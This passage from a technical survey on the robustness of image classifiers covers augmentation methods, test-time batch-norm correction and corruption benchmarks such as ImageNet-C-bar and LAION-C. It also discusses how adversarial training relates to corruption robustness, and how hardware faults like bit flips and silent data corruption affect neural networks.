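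Averaging the chains and adding the consistency term both contribute to AugMix's results. One network's error rate on CIFAR-10-C was 26.9% with standard training and 17.0% with random chains of operations. Averaging the chains lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency term lowered it to 11.2%. On ImageNet-C, AugMix reduced ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6% to 68.4% and slightly improved its clean accuracy.

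The gain varies with who trains the network. Most other papers report 76.7% for the untreated ResNet-50. The AugMix network that Hendrycks and colleagues released scores 65.3%, but a 2026 comparison measured 72.8% for AugMix.

### Correcting a network's statistics at test time

A network can also adjust to a corruption after training. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside the network so that each feature has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They use averages and variances recorded during training, which may be wrong for corrupted images. Suppose a feature averaged 2 on the training images but averages 5 in fog. The layer still subtracts 2, so the next layer receives values around 3 instead of 0.

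Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, recomputed these statistics from the corrupted pictures. This needs no labels and leaves the network's weights alone. With only a few pictures, the new statistics would be unreliable, so they blended them with the old ones:

μ = (N · μ_train + n · μ_test) / (N + n)

Here n is the number of corrupted pictures, and N is the number of pictures the old average counts as. With N = 16 and eight foggy pictures, the average in the example becomes (16 × 2 + 8 × 5)/24 = 3.

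ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7% to 71.4% when the correction used a single picture, to 65.0% with eight and to 62.2% with all 50,000. The correction helped all 25 network designs tested, typically by about ten points. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently reports large improvements from the same correction. Because adjusting only two numbers per feature recovers so much accuracy, corruption evidently changes the scale of the features but leaves much of their useful information intact.

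The correction works only if many pictures share the same corruption. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions together, it lowered the error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%. It could help a car driving through a sandstorm, where the camera records the same kind of disturbance for minutes, but probably not a website that receives pictures from thousands of different phones. A score obtained this way also measures something different from an ordinary ImageNet-C score, for which the network must judge each picture on its own.

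### More data, and newer training methods

Schneider and colleagues also tested networks trained on far more pictures. The network ResNeXt-101 had an mCE of 66.6% when trained on ImageNet alone. After initial training on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, the same design scored 51.7%, and a larger version scored 45.7%. Recomputing the statistics no longer helped either Instagram-trained network and made the larger one slightly worse. Training on so many varied pictures seems to have already made their internal values steady.

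For ResNet-50, several papers start from the same untreated accuracy on ImageNet-C, so it is possible to compare methods directly:

| Method | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.2% |
| Resetting the early layers (2026) | 43.1% |
| AugMix | 48.3% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 49.4% |
| Ordinary training, recomputed statistics | 50.7% |
| AugMix, recomputed statistics | 59.8% |

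The 2026 entry comes from *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, in which Yang, Shi and colleagues found that a network's first layers respond most similarly to clean and corrupted pictures early in training, and that this similarity then fades. Their method returns those layers to an earlier state partway through training and then lets them change only slowly. They left out AugMix and similar augmentations to isolate the effect. A stronger training recipe raised the figure to 46.5%.

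*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper by the same team, reports results for current methods. Modern training recipes, which combine stronger augmentation with better optimisation, lower ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 66.5%. ConvNeXt, a newer network design, reaches 53.6%. The paper's method finds the internal features that corruption disturbs least and replaces the others with rearranged copies of these. This lowers mCE further, to 61.5% for ResNet-50 and 50.7% for ConvNeXt, but reduces clean accuracy by about one point.

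Models trained without extra data have improved modestly. By 2020, a ResNeXt-101 trained with AugMix and a related method, DeepAugment, already had an mCE of 44.5%, or 38.0% with recomputed statistics.

### Do the training images resemble the test?

The rule against training on test corruptions bans only exact copies, so a permitted operation can look much the same as a banned one. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 networks on images made by overlaying shifted copies of the original. The networks became much better at handling motion blur, which was not in their training data but looks similar to overlaid shifted copies.

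AugMix also overlays copies of an image, some of them shifted. On ImageNet-C, it reduced the corruption error for motion blur from 84% to 66%, the largest improvement for any corruption except low contrast. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

Mintun and colleagues measured how closely training operations resemble a test corruption by comparing how they change the features in the last hidden layer of an ordinary network. They calculated the distance between the corruption's average effect and the closest effect among 100,000 randomly generated training operations. Across 512 combinations of simple operations, error rates tended to be lower when this distance was shorter. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions; brightness was one of the exceptions.

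The closest operation was used because a few relevant examples are enough to keep the error rate low. A network trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur had a low error rate on impulse noise until almost none of its training pictures contained that noise.

If augmentations help because they resemble the test corruptions, the gains should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, including checkerboards, sparkles and ripples of a single frequency. They adjusted the severity so that an ordinary network had about the same error rate on the new set, ImageNet-C-bar, as on ImageNet-C. They settled on the selection procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed.

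| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Patches of Gaussian noise | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Noise patches and AugMix perform equally well on the original test, but on the new one AugMix keeps about 60% of its advantage over ordinary training, while noise patches keep about an eighth. Networks whose robustness comes mainly from other sources, such as their design or extra data, showed no consistent drop, so the new corruptions are not simply harder.

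The averages combine very different results for individual corruptions. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error rate by 31 points for single-frequency noise but by little more than two for one of the sparkle corruptions. A slightly different choice of ten corruptions could have changed the ranking.

Mintun and colleagues still see value in augmentation. A network trained on one operation also learns to handle similar ones, and adding unrelated operations does little harm. A broad mixture therefore has a good chance of including something close to a corruption that nobody anticipated. They recommend developing a method on one set of corruptions and running the final test on a dissimilar set.

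Some researchers now report results on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar, as Yang and colleagues do in *Suppress and Diversify*. In their tests, the modern training recipe for ResNet-50 lowers the mean corruption error (mCE) by 10.2 points on ImageNet-C and 13.3 on ImageNet-C-bar. Their own method lowers an ordinary ResNet-50's mCE by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C and 1.2 on ImageNet-C-bar. When added to AugMix, it lowers the mCE by 4.7 points on ImageNet-C but raises it slightly on ImageNet-C-bar.

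### Synthetic corruptions and natural shifts

Software generates all these corruptions. In practice, pictures also differ from the training data because people took them in other places, with other cameras or for other purposes. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori and colleagues argued that robustness to synthetic corruptions often carries over weakly or not at all to these natural shifts. Hendrycks and others were more optimistic in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, published the same year.

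Mintun and colleagues suggest that both papers could be right, because they used different sets of images. Training on synthetic blur may help with photographs from a shaky camera but do nothing for a chair seen from an unusual angle. They did not test this possible explanation on real-world corruptions.

Figures from Schneider and colleagues provide a partial check on whether these gains extend to images that noise or blur filters could not have produced. AugMix lowered ResNet-50's error rate by 9.1 points on ImageNet-C and by 4.8 on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other artistic versions of ImageNet's objects. Adding DeepAugment increased the gains to 18.9 and 10.6 points. In both cases, the gain on ImageNet-R was a little over half the gain on ImageNet-C.

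Recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics gave less consistent results. It cut the error rate from 63.8% to 59.9% on ImageNet-R, but only from 78.2% to 76.0% on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects and has no single systematic difference from ImageNet. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because ResNet-50 misclassifies them, the error rate stayed above 99%.

This evidence supports a weaker version of the objection. A better score on ImageNet-C is some reason to expect better performance on natural shifts, but how much better depends heavily on the shift. An engineer who cares about a particular shift, such as a hospital's switch to a new scanner model, needs images from that scanner.

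### LAION-C and web-trained models

It is hard to find a corruption that is new to models trained on web images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a large public collection of web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar images. They argue that a high score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a model was trained on similar corruptions. Current models' scores on a simplified version of ImageNet-C had also levelled off, so the test no longer separated them well.

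Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six distortions that are too artificial to be common online:

- Mosaic: small tiles, each a different photograph of matching colour, replace the picture.
- Glitched: horizontal sections and colour channels slide sideways.
- Vertical lines: short coloured strokes redraw the picture.
- Geometric shapes: hundreds of squares, circles and stars cover it.
- Stickers: small patches from other photographs cover it.
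- Luminance checkerboard: alternate squares become much lighter or darker.

Li and colleagues merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people could take the same test as models. Each distortion has five intensities. The set has 273 pictures per class, which gives 131,040 images across all distortions and intensities.

The study tested 58 vision models and 19 people. Each person saw 600 distorted pictures in a darkened room. Each picture stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds, and the person then had two seconds to click one of 16 icons. People who scored well earned a cash bonus. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five intensities of distortion. Random guessing would give about 6%.

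| | All six | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Shapes | Stickers | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5% | 48.8% | 70.8% | 53.6% | 81.0% | 53.4% | 97.2% |
| EVA02-L | 66.8% | 53.6% | 78.2% | 58.2% | 76.4% | 40.6% | 93.6% |
| Best human | 55.2% | 58.0% | 78.7% | 55.3% | 40.4% | 35.7% | 63.4% |
| Average human | 47.0% | 50.8% | 71.0% | 43.6% | 34.3% | 29.1% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 18.8% | 21.2% | 7.0% | 23.4% |

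EVA-G and EVA02-L are large vision transformers trained on tens of millions of pictures. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best human observers, although people were far ahead a few years earlier. The 55.2% is the average of the best human score on each distortion. Each person apparently saw only two of the six distortions, so the average combines scores from several people, which makes it a demanding standard. The models' lead comes from shapes, stickers and checkerboards. The best person still beat both models on mosaics.

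The models may not recognise objects the way people do. The models and the people tended to make mistakes on different pictures. At the highest intensity, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models guess what it is from the background still visible, such as water around a boat. A model that relies on background could do well on this test but fail to recognise a boat on a trailer.

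Li and colleagues chose the distortions in LAION-C partly by testing candidates on current networks and favouring the hard ones. They also set the highest intensity so that either people or one particular vision transformer would do no better than guessing. Scores on LAION-C may therefore underestimate how well models would perform on a randomly chosen new distortion. The distorted pictures still contain enough information to solve the task, since training one model on the same distortions raised its average accuracy from about 57% to 88%.

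Web-trained models have already seen blur and fog, so a high ImageNet-C score is now weak evidence that they can handle corruptions they haven't seen. ImageNet-C is still a reasonable test for someone who wants a camera to work in fog, because for that purpose it doesn't matter whether the model learned about fog from the web.

Li and colleagues also tested two multimodal models, which accept text and images. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, close to the best human average but well below the EVA models. Small pictures within the larger picture often misled them. For example, when GPT-4o was shown a mosaic of a fruit, it answered "butterfly" because several tiles contained butterflies. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to the multimodal models of late 2026.

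## Whether one kind of robustness brings the other

Training against attackers and training for corruptions require different methods, so an engineer who needs both kinds of robustness would like one to bring the other. A simple argument for relying on worst-case training is that if no change in a set can fool a model, no random change from that set can either. Fog and blur are changes to pixel values, so by this argument a model that withstands the worst changes should withstand them too.

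### The containment argument

Let P be any probability distribution that only produces changes in the attacker's permitted set Δ. Then

E over δ from P of [ L( f(x + δ), y ) ] ≤ max over δ in Δ of L( f(x + δ), y )

because an average cannot exceed a maximum. The inequality always holds, but it protects a model from corruptions only if the corruptions lie in Δ and the maximum is low.

Most corruptions lie far outside the usual Δ. Kireev and colleagues measured the average l2 distance between clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images for 15 corruptions at five severities. The averages range from 0.43 for the faintest defocus blur to 12.95 for the strongest brightening. An attacker who may change each value by up to 8/255 can move an image an l2 distance of at most 1.74, and only six of the 75 averages are below that. Even those six may change some values by more than 8/255.

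Enlarging the attacker's set Δ until it contains the corruptions doesn't work. The strongest brightening changes a typical pixel value by about 60 steps, and an attacker allowed changes that large could redraw much of the picture. Bartoldson and colleagues found that even attacks limited to 8 steps sometimes change what a picture shows.

The maximum isn't low either. The best CIFAR-10 networks withstand attacks on only about three-quarters of test images, and for the rest the inequality doesn't limit the average. Lowering the maximum can also raise the average, as adversarial training did in the comparison by Rice and colleagues.

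The argument therefore guarantees very little about fog or blur. Adversarial training might still help with them for some other reason, but it would take experiments to find out.

### Conflicting experiments

Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training raised a network's average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by about as much as training on Gaussian noise did. Adversarial training helped more than noise training with blur but less with noise. Both methods lowered accuracy in fog and at low contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, accuracy fell from 85.7% with ordinary training to 55.3% with adversarial training.

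Rusak and colleagues tested networks that other researchers had trained and found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 29.1%, against 39.2% for an ordinary one, and the larger ResNet-152 scored 35.0% against 45.0%. Adversarial training reduced the ResNet-152's accuracy from 49.1% to 4.6% in fog and from 42.8% to 9.3% at low contrast. On pixelated images, however, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 did better than the ordinary one, with 53.4% against 44.8%. Its accuracy on clean images was 60.5%, against about 75% for the ordinary network, a larger drop in percentage points than on corrupted images.

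A third group found no effect in either direction. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) trained networks to sort ImageNet pictures into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. They tested ten disturbances, including some that ImageNet-C lacks, such as rotation and objects blocking the view. Their score is accuracy on disturbed images divided by accuracy on clean ones, so 1 means the disturbance does not lower accuracy.

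| Disturbance | Ordinary training | Adversarial training (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Translation | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Average of all ten | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Adversarial training had large effects on robustness to most of the disturbances that Laugros and colleagues tested, but the gains happened to cancel the losses. With more kinds of noise and fewer geometric changes in the test, the same networks would have shown a clear benefit. These results suggest that the two kinds of robustness are not independent, although Laugros and colleagues concluded that they are.

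All three groups found that adversarially trained networks did badly on low-contrast images, so they disagree less about individual corruptions than about the average. Small differences in procedure can also change the results a great deal. Ford and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory, whereas the public ImageNet-C files are JPEG-compressed. One of their noise-trained ImageNet networks labelled 57% of images correctly when the most severe Gaussian noise was applied in memory, but only 10% when the compressed files were used, although people can hardly see the difference.

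### The effect of the training budget

Kireev and colleagues pointed out that earlier studies had mostly used published models, whose makers had chosen the budget to resist attacks and had not adjusted it for corruptions. The team therefore trained a small network, ResNet-18, with many different budgets.

Its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was about 74.6% with ordinary training, 82.7% with an l-infinity budget of 1/255, and 73.8% with the usual 8/255. A budget of one brightness step thus gave a gain of eight points, and the standard budget gave a slight loss. The pattern was the same for l2 budgets:

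| Corruption | No attack | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 62.7% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 86.0% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 93.2% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Low contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
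| Average of all 15 | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

Their explanation is that adversarial training makes a network steadier under noise but less accurate on clean pictures, and that these effects grow at different rates. A small budget makes the network much steadier, while clean accuracy falls only from 95.1% to 93.6% at a budget of 0.1. Larger budgets add little steadiness and reduce clean accuracy further, and a network that is worse at recognising clean pictures is usually worse at recognising corrupted ones.

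They chose the budget using the test corruptions, which could have made the result look better than it was. But when they chose it again using four other corruptions, they got the same budget for both methods on CIFAR-10.

The budget doesn't fully explain the results. Ford and colleagues' network was trained with a budget of 8/255 and still gained accuracy on corrupted images on average. Kireev and colleagues attribute this to a different network and different training settings. The benefit also shrank to less than one percentage point on larger pictures. On ImageNet-100, which has a hundred of ImageNet's thousand classes, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 47.5% with ordinary training to 47.7% with the best l-infinity budget and 48.4% with the best l2 budget. A well-chosen budget still seems to avoid the harm that Rusak and colleagues saw on ImageNet.

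Much of the CIFAR-10-C gain comes from the noise corruptions. Averaging the per-corruption accuracies for the other twelve corruptions gives 80.1% for ordinary training and 83.8% for adversarial training with an l2 budget of 0.1. That gain is under four points, compared with almost nine on the full set.

These gains can't come from corrupted images falling within the training budget of 0.1, since even the faintest corruption is on average four times that far from the clean image. Kireev and colleagues propose the flat-boundary mechanism, which Ford and colleagues suggested for noise, as a possible explanation. Under this mechanism, pushing the nearest part of the decision boundary away also pushes it away in most other directions. Kireev and colleagues note that corruptions are more varied than the Gaussian noise for which Ford and colleagues tested the mechanism.

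### Overfitting to one level of noise

If adversarial training helps mainly by making a network steadier, training with plain Gaussian noise might help as much with less computation. In Kireev and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-C, a network trained with noise on every image reached 80.5% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for adversarial training. A network trained with noise on only half of the images reached 85.0%.

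The difference arises because Gaussian noise vectors nearly all have the same length, about 2.77 for CIFAR-10 images and σ = 0.05. Training on them lowers the average loss on a thin shell at that distance from each image but doesn't limit the loss closer to the image. The network therefore specialised in one noise level, which Kireev and colleagues call σ-overfitting. Including clean images in the batch also trains the network at the centre of the shell. Adversarial training lowers the maximum loss over a whole ball around each image, including the centre, and did not show this problem.

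The effect was stronger on ImageNet-100. Adding noise to every training image gave 46.7% accuracy on corrupted images, slightly worse than ordinary training, while adding it to half of the training images gave 55.2%. Even the network trained with noise on half of the images had a loss about 1.6 times as high at σ = 0.2 as at the stronger σ = 0.45.

Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, so comparing the 85.0% with adversarial training's score isn't fair. Without the three noise corruptions, the half-and-half network averages 83.9% on CIFAR-10-C, and adversarial training averages 83.8%. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training therefore had no advantage, on average, over well-mixed random noise against blur, weather and digital corruptions.

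### Why fog and low contrast get worse

The loss of clean accuracy is too small to explain the loss of accuracy in fog. At an l2 budget of 0.1, clean accuracy falls by 1.5 points, while accuracy in fog falls by 11 points.

The usual explanation comes from *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin and others, 2019). Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image and make up broad areas such as the sky, and high-frequency waves make up edges and grain. Pixel noise has much of its energy at high frequencies, while fog and low contrast mainly affect low frequencies.

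Researchers test which frequencies a network is sensitive to by adding noise of a single frequency and direction to every test image, recording the error rate, and repeating this for every other frequency and direction. They plot the error rates as a map, with the lowest frequencies in the middle and the highest at the edges. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019) uses noise with an l2 norm of 4 for CIFAR-10.

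Yin and others found that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was highly sensitive to perturbations at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise both made the network far more robust at high frequencies and less robust at the lowest. A network that relies less on fine detail presumably relies more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog and low contrast weaken.

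Yin and others tried to fix this by training on low-frequency disturbances as well, but it failed and even lowered accuracy in fog. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) attributes the failure to the fact that natural images consist mostly of low frequencies, so random changes to those frequencies destroy what makes a picture look natural.

Frequency is at best part of the explanation. Brightening a whole picture evenly is about as low in frequency as a change can be, and by l2 distance it is as large as fog. But adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 lowers accuracy on brightened images by only 1.3 points. Noise and blur both affect high frequencies, so training on one might be expected to help with the other. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), researchers fine-tuned vision transformers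 on 10,000 ImageNet pictures with either blur or noise. The networks improved on the kind of corruption they had trained on, with no gain or harm on the other. (The title calls this training "adversarial", but nobody searched for changes that would fool the network.)

### Combining a search with realistic changes

Several methods try to keep the benefits of adversarial training without the loss of accuracy in fog. AdvProp trains on both clean and attacked images but gives each kind its own batch-normalisation layers, and uses only the clean-image layers at test time. In Kireev and colleagues' tests, AdvProp was 94.7% accurate on clean images and 88.2% accurate in fog, almost the same as ordinary training. It was still less accurate on images with altered contrast, at 68.6% compared with 76.4% for ordinary training.

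AdvProp averaged 82.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, only 0.2 points above adversarial training with an l-infinity budget. Kireev and colleagues saw little reason to prefer it, since it can take up to 50% longer to train. But that average includes noise corruptions, on which AdvProp is relatively weak. On the other twelve corruptions it averaged 84.8%, one point above adversarial training with an l2 budget, so it may be worth the extra training time when weather matters more than sensor noise.

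Kireev and colleagues' own variant applies the attack to values inside the network as well as to the pixels, so as to limit the attack by a distance that matches human judgements of similarity better than l2 does. Its accuracy was 84.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 48.8% on ImageNet-100. AugMix, which involves no attack, reached 88.6% and 59.3%. Adding the attack to AugMix raised these figures to 89.6% and 61.1%, so the network learns partly different things from the two methods.

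Rusak and colleagues' learned noise also comes from a worst-case search:

minimise over θ, maximise over φ: E over (x, y) of [ E over δ from p_φ of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

Here θ is the classifier's weights and p_φ is the generator's noise distribution. The formula combines the two definitions of robustness because it takes a maximum over distributions and an average over the noise drawn from them. Gaussian noise typically had to reach an l2 length of 39.0 before an ordinary ResNet-50 made an error, while learned noise had to reach only 16.2. The classifier tended to lose its robustness to earlier noise patterns as the generator produced new ones. Rusak and colleagues therefore kept old generators and mixed their noise into the training, which raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 48.9% to 51.1%. Accuracy fell by only about two points on foggy images and rose by about four on low-contrast ones.

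A search can also cover realistic changes directly. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, used a generative network G(x, z) that had learned to add weather to a picture of a road sign. The numbers in z control what the weather looks like. Training then minimises the loss under the worst weather:

minimise over θ: E over (x, y) of [ max over z in Z of L( f_θ(G(x, z)), y ) ]

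They compared three ways of choosing z, all of which Robey and others had proposed earlier. The first is a single random draw. The second takes ten random draws and keeps the one with the highest loss. The third runs projected gradient descent on z for ten steps. The table gives accuracy in the heaviest rain in CURE-TSR, the road-sign collection of Temel and colleagues:

| Training | Accuracy in heaviest rain |
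|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, on pixels, 8/255 | 54.0% |
| AugMix | 29.7% |
| One random draw of weather | 59.2% |
| Worst of ten draws | 59.5% |
| Gradient search over weather | 62.8% |

Searching over weather helped, unlike searching over pixels, which did harm, but most of the weather model's benefit doesn't depend on the search. In the heaviest snow, accuracy was about the same with a single random draw (76.1%) as with the gradient search (75.8%). The severity of the training weather mattered more in rain, where training on milder weather raised accuracy at the heaviest level to 66.1% with random draws and 70.2% with the search. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues recommend random draws for mild corruptions because the draws need far less computation.

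The comparison favours the weather methods, because their generator had learned about rain and snow while pixel attacks and AugMix use no such knowledge. The classifier also had only two convolutional layers, and the sign images were just 32 by 32 pixels. An engineer who has pictures of the expected weather should probably use them in training, but these results don't show how a large modern network would respond.

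### Does training on corruptions stop attacks?

The containment argument doesn't apply in this direction, because a low average is compatible with a very high maximum. Laugros and colleagues trained a network on all ten of their disturbances, which raised its average score on them from 0.85 to 0.97. When an attacker with full access used the fast gradient sign method, the network scored 0.02, the same as the ordinary network. Under PGD it scored 0.01, compared with 0.00 for the ordinary network.

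Ford and colleagues, however, found that training on Gaussian noise moderately improved robustness to small attacks, and so did Rusak and colleagues on ImageNet:

| Training | Clean | l2 attack, 0.12 | l-infinity attack, 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.3% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Learned noise | 75.7% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial | 60.5% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

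The results probably disagree because the attack budgets differed. An l-infinity budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step, while Laugros and colleagues allowed between about 1 and 13 steps. Noise training seems to move the decision boundary just far enough to stop some extremely small attacks. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark showed that it is useless against an attacker with the standard budget of 8 steps.

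The one advantage of noise training in the table is that it doesn't reduce clean accuracy. It is a reasonable choice for someone who faces only corruptions. It doesn't make the model easier to attack, but it is no substitute for adversarial training where attackers are present.

### When the surroundings change

Test pictures may also differ from the training data without being corrupted. A network might learn to recognise water birds partly by the water behind them, then fail on a duck standing in a field. The water is a spurious feature, meaning it usually appears with the label but doesn't determine it, while the bird's appearance is the core feature.

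Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi argued in 2022 that adversarial training can make a model rely more on spurious features, so that it becomes more robust to attacks but less robust to shifts in those features. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, looked for conditions under which the opposite happens. They analysed a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature, both normally distributed within each class. To make the mathematics tractable, they fitted a classifier to clean data, attacked the data once using that classifier, and fitted a second classifier to the attacked data. They compared the two classifiers on test data in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label.

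Adversarial training can make a classifier rely more or less on a spurious feature, depending on which features are stronger. Suppose the core feature averages 2 in one class and −2 in the other, the spurious feature averages 1 and −1, and both have the same spread. In the training data the two features almost always agree. An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.5 shifts both towards the wrong class by 0.5, leaving averages of 1.5 and 0.5. The core feature was twice as strong as the spurious one and is now three times as strong, so a classifier trained against this attack relies on it more. If the spurious feature is stronger at the start, the same attack increases its relative strength instead. An l2 attacker shifts each feature in proportion to its weight in the classifier, so in this example both lose the same share and the core feature remains twice as strong.

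The full analysis gives similar results. Attacks of both types can make the second classifier worse on the shifted data when the spurious feature is easier to separate than the core feature and strongly correlated with the label. L-infinity attacks can make it better if the correlation is moderate or if the core feature is easier to separate. Wang and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with two features, and found the same pattern when they attacked the data again at every training step, as in ordinary adversarial training.

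They did not test photographs, where it is hard to measure how separable a feature is, so nobody can yet use these conditions to predict whether adversarial training will help a particular image classifier. On real images, adversarial training has shown little effect in either direction. Kireev and colleagues' adversarially trained ImageNet-100 networks were 33.2% accurate on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of the same objects, the same as networks with ordinary training.

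## Accidental hardware faults

Unlike weather and blur, which change a model's input, a faulty chip can change the model's weights or arithmetic, so one fault can affect every input the model processes.

### One flipped bit

Many large models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent E, and seven hold the fraction F:

value = ± 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/128)

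A weight of 0.0078125 is 2⁻⁷, so its stored exponent E is 120 and its fraction F is 0. In binary, 120 is 01111000. The first bit is worth 128, so flipping it raises E to 248 and turns the weight into 2¹²¹, or about 2.7 × 10³⁶. Flipping the last fraction bit instead changes the weight by less than 1%.

| Flipped bit | Value of the weight |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0078125 |
| Sign | −0.0078125 |
| Exponent bit worth 128 | 2.7 × 10³⁶ |
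| Exponent bit worth 64 | 4.2 × 10⁻²² |
| Exponent bit worth 4 | 0.125 |
| Exponent bit worth 1 | 0.015625 |
| First fraction bit | 0.01171875 |
| Last fraction bit | 0.00787 |

Each unit in a neural network adds up hundreds or thousands of products. The sum loses only one small term if a weight shrinks to almost zero, but if the weight becomes 2.7 × 10³⁶, its term swamps all the others and the later layers receive an enormous number whatever the picture shows. Almost every weight in a trained network is between −2 and 2 and so has a 0 in its top exponent bit. Flipping that bit to 1 can make the weight this large. Since it is one of sixteen bits, a random flip has about a 6% chance of hitting it, and most other flips do no visible harm.

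Some number formats limit the damage from a bit flip. If a network stores each weight as one of 256 evenly spaced values, flipping one bit can change the weight by at most about half the range.

### Why bits go wrong

A particle from a cosmic ray can leave enough charge in a memory cell to flip its bit. Engineers call this a soft error, because the cell still works and writing a new value to it corrects the error. A manufacturing defect is permanent, but it may cause errors only at certain temperatures or with certain numbers.

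Transistors also slow down as a chip ages, until a signal arrives too late for the clock tick that should have captured it. Designers leave a safety margin for this. Evelyn Landman of the chip-monitoring company proteanTecs, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks*, says that the margin may be too small, and that ageing in neighbouring chips that supply power or clock signals can also cause problems.

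Operators sometimes accept errors to save energy. The energy a circuit uses each time it switches is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage by 20% saves about 36% of that energy. But the weakest memory cells then start to fail. Researchers have trained networks to tolerate a certain rate of these errors.

Some experimental chips store a weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell, which changes gradually instead of flipping. In phase-change memory, a common model of this drift is

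G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^(−ν)

where G is the conductance, t is the time since someone programmed the cell, and ν is a small constant. If ν is 0.05, the conductance falls by about 30% between one minute and one day. If all cells drifted equally, multiplying every output by the same factor would undo the effect. But ν varies from cell to cell, so the weights also change relative to one another.

### Silent data corruption

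A computer often detects a hardware fault and either corrects it or stops with an error message. In silent data corruption, it returns a wrong result with no sign of a fault. Two reports in 2021 described how often this happens in large data centres.

Engineers at Meta, then called Facebook, had been investigating the problem since 2018. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reported that they had found hundreds of processors that silently corrupted data in a fleet of hundreds of thousands of servers. These processors made repeatable mistakes, whereas radiation, which many engineers had blamed for such errors, strikes at random. One processor computed 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0, when the answer is about 156.

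Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, called processor cores "mercurial" if they occasionally compute wrongly but otherwise seem healthy. Google and Facebook were both finding a few such cores per several thousand machines. The Google team attributed them to minor manufacturing defects.

Later estimates are similar. In an article on AI hardware reliability, Meta (2025) put silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for soft errors. Electronic Design's *How Multi-Stage Detection Prevents Silent Data Corruption in AI Processors* cites a figure from Alibaba of 361 defective parts per million, or about one in 2,800. These figures count only detected faults. An article on the blog Computer Architecture Today argues that nobody can properly measure the rate of an error that is silent by definition.

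### Faults in large training runs

Training a large language model uses thousands of connected chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), so a fault in one can stop or corrupt the whole job. Meta used about 16,000 GPUs to train Llama 3. Vashishtha (2026) reports in *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back* that the job stopped 466 times over 54 days, and that 419 of those interruptions were unexpected. About 78% of the unexpected interruptions had confirmed or suspected hardware causes.

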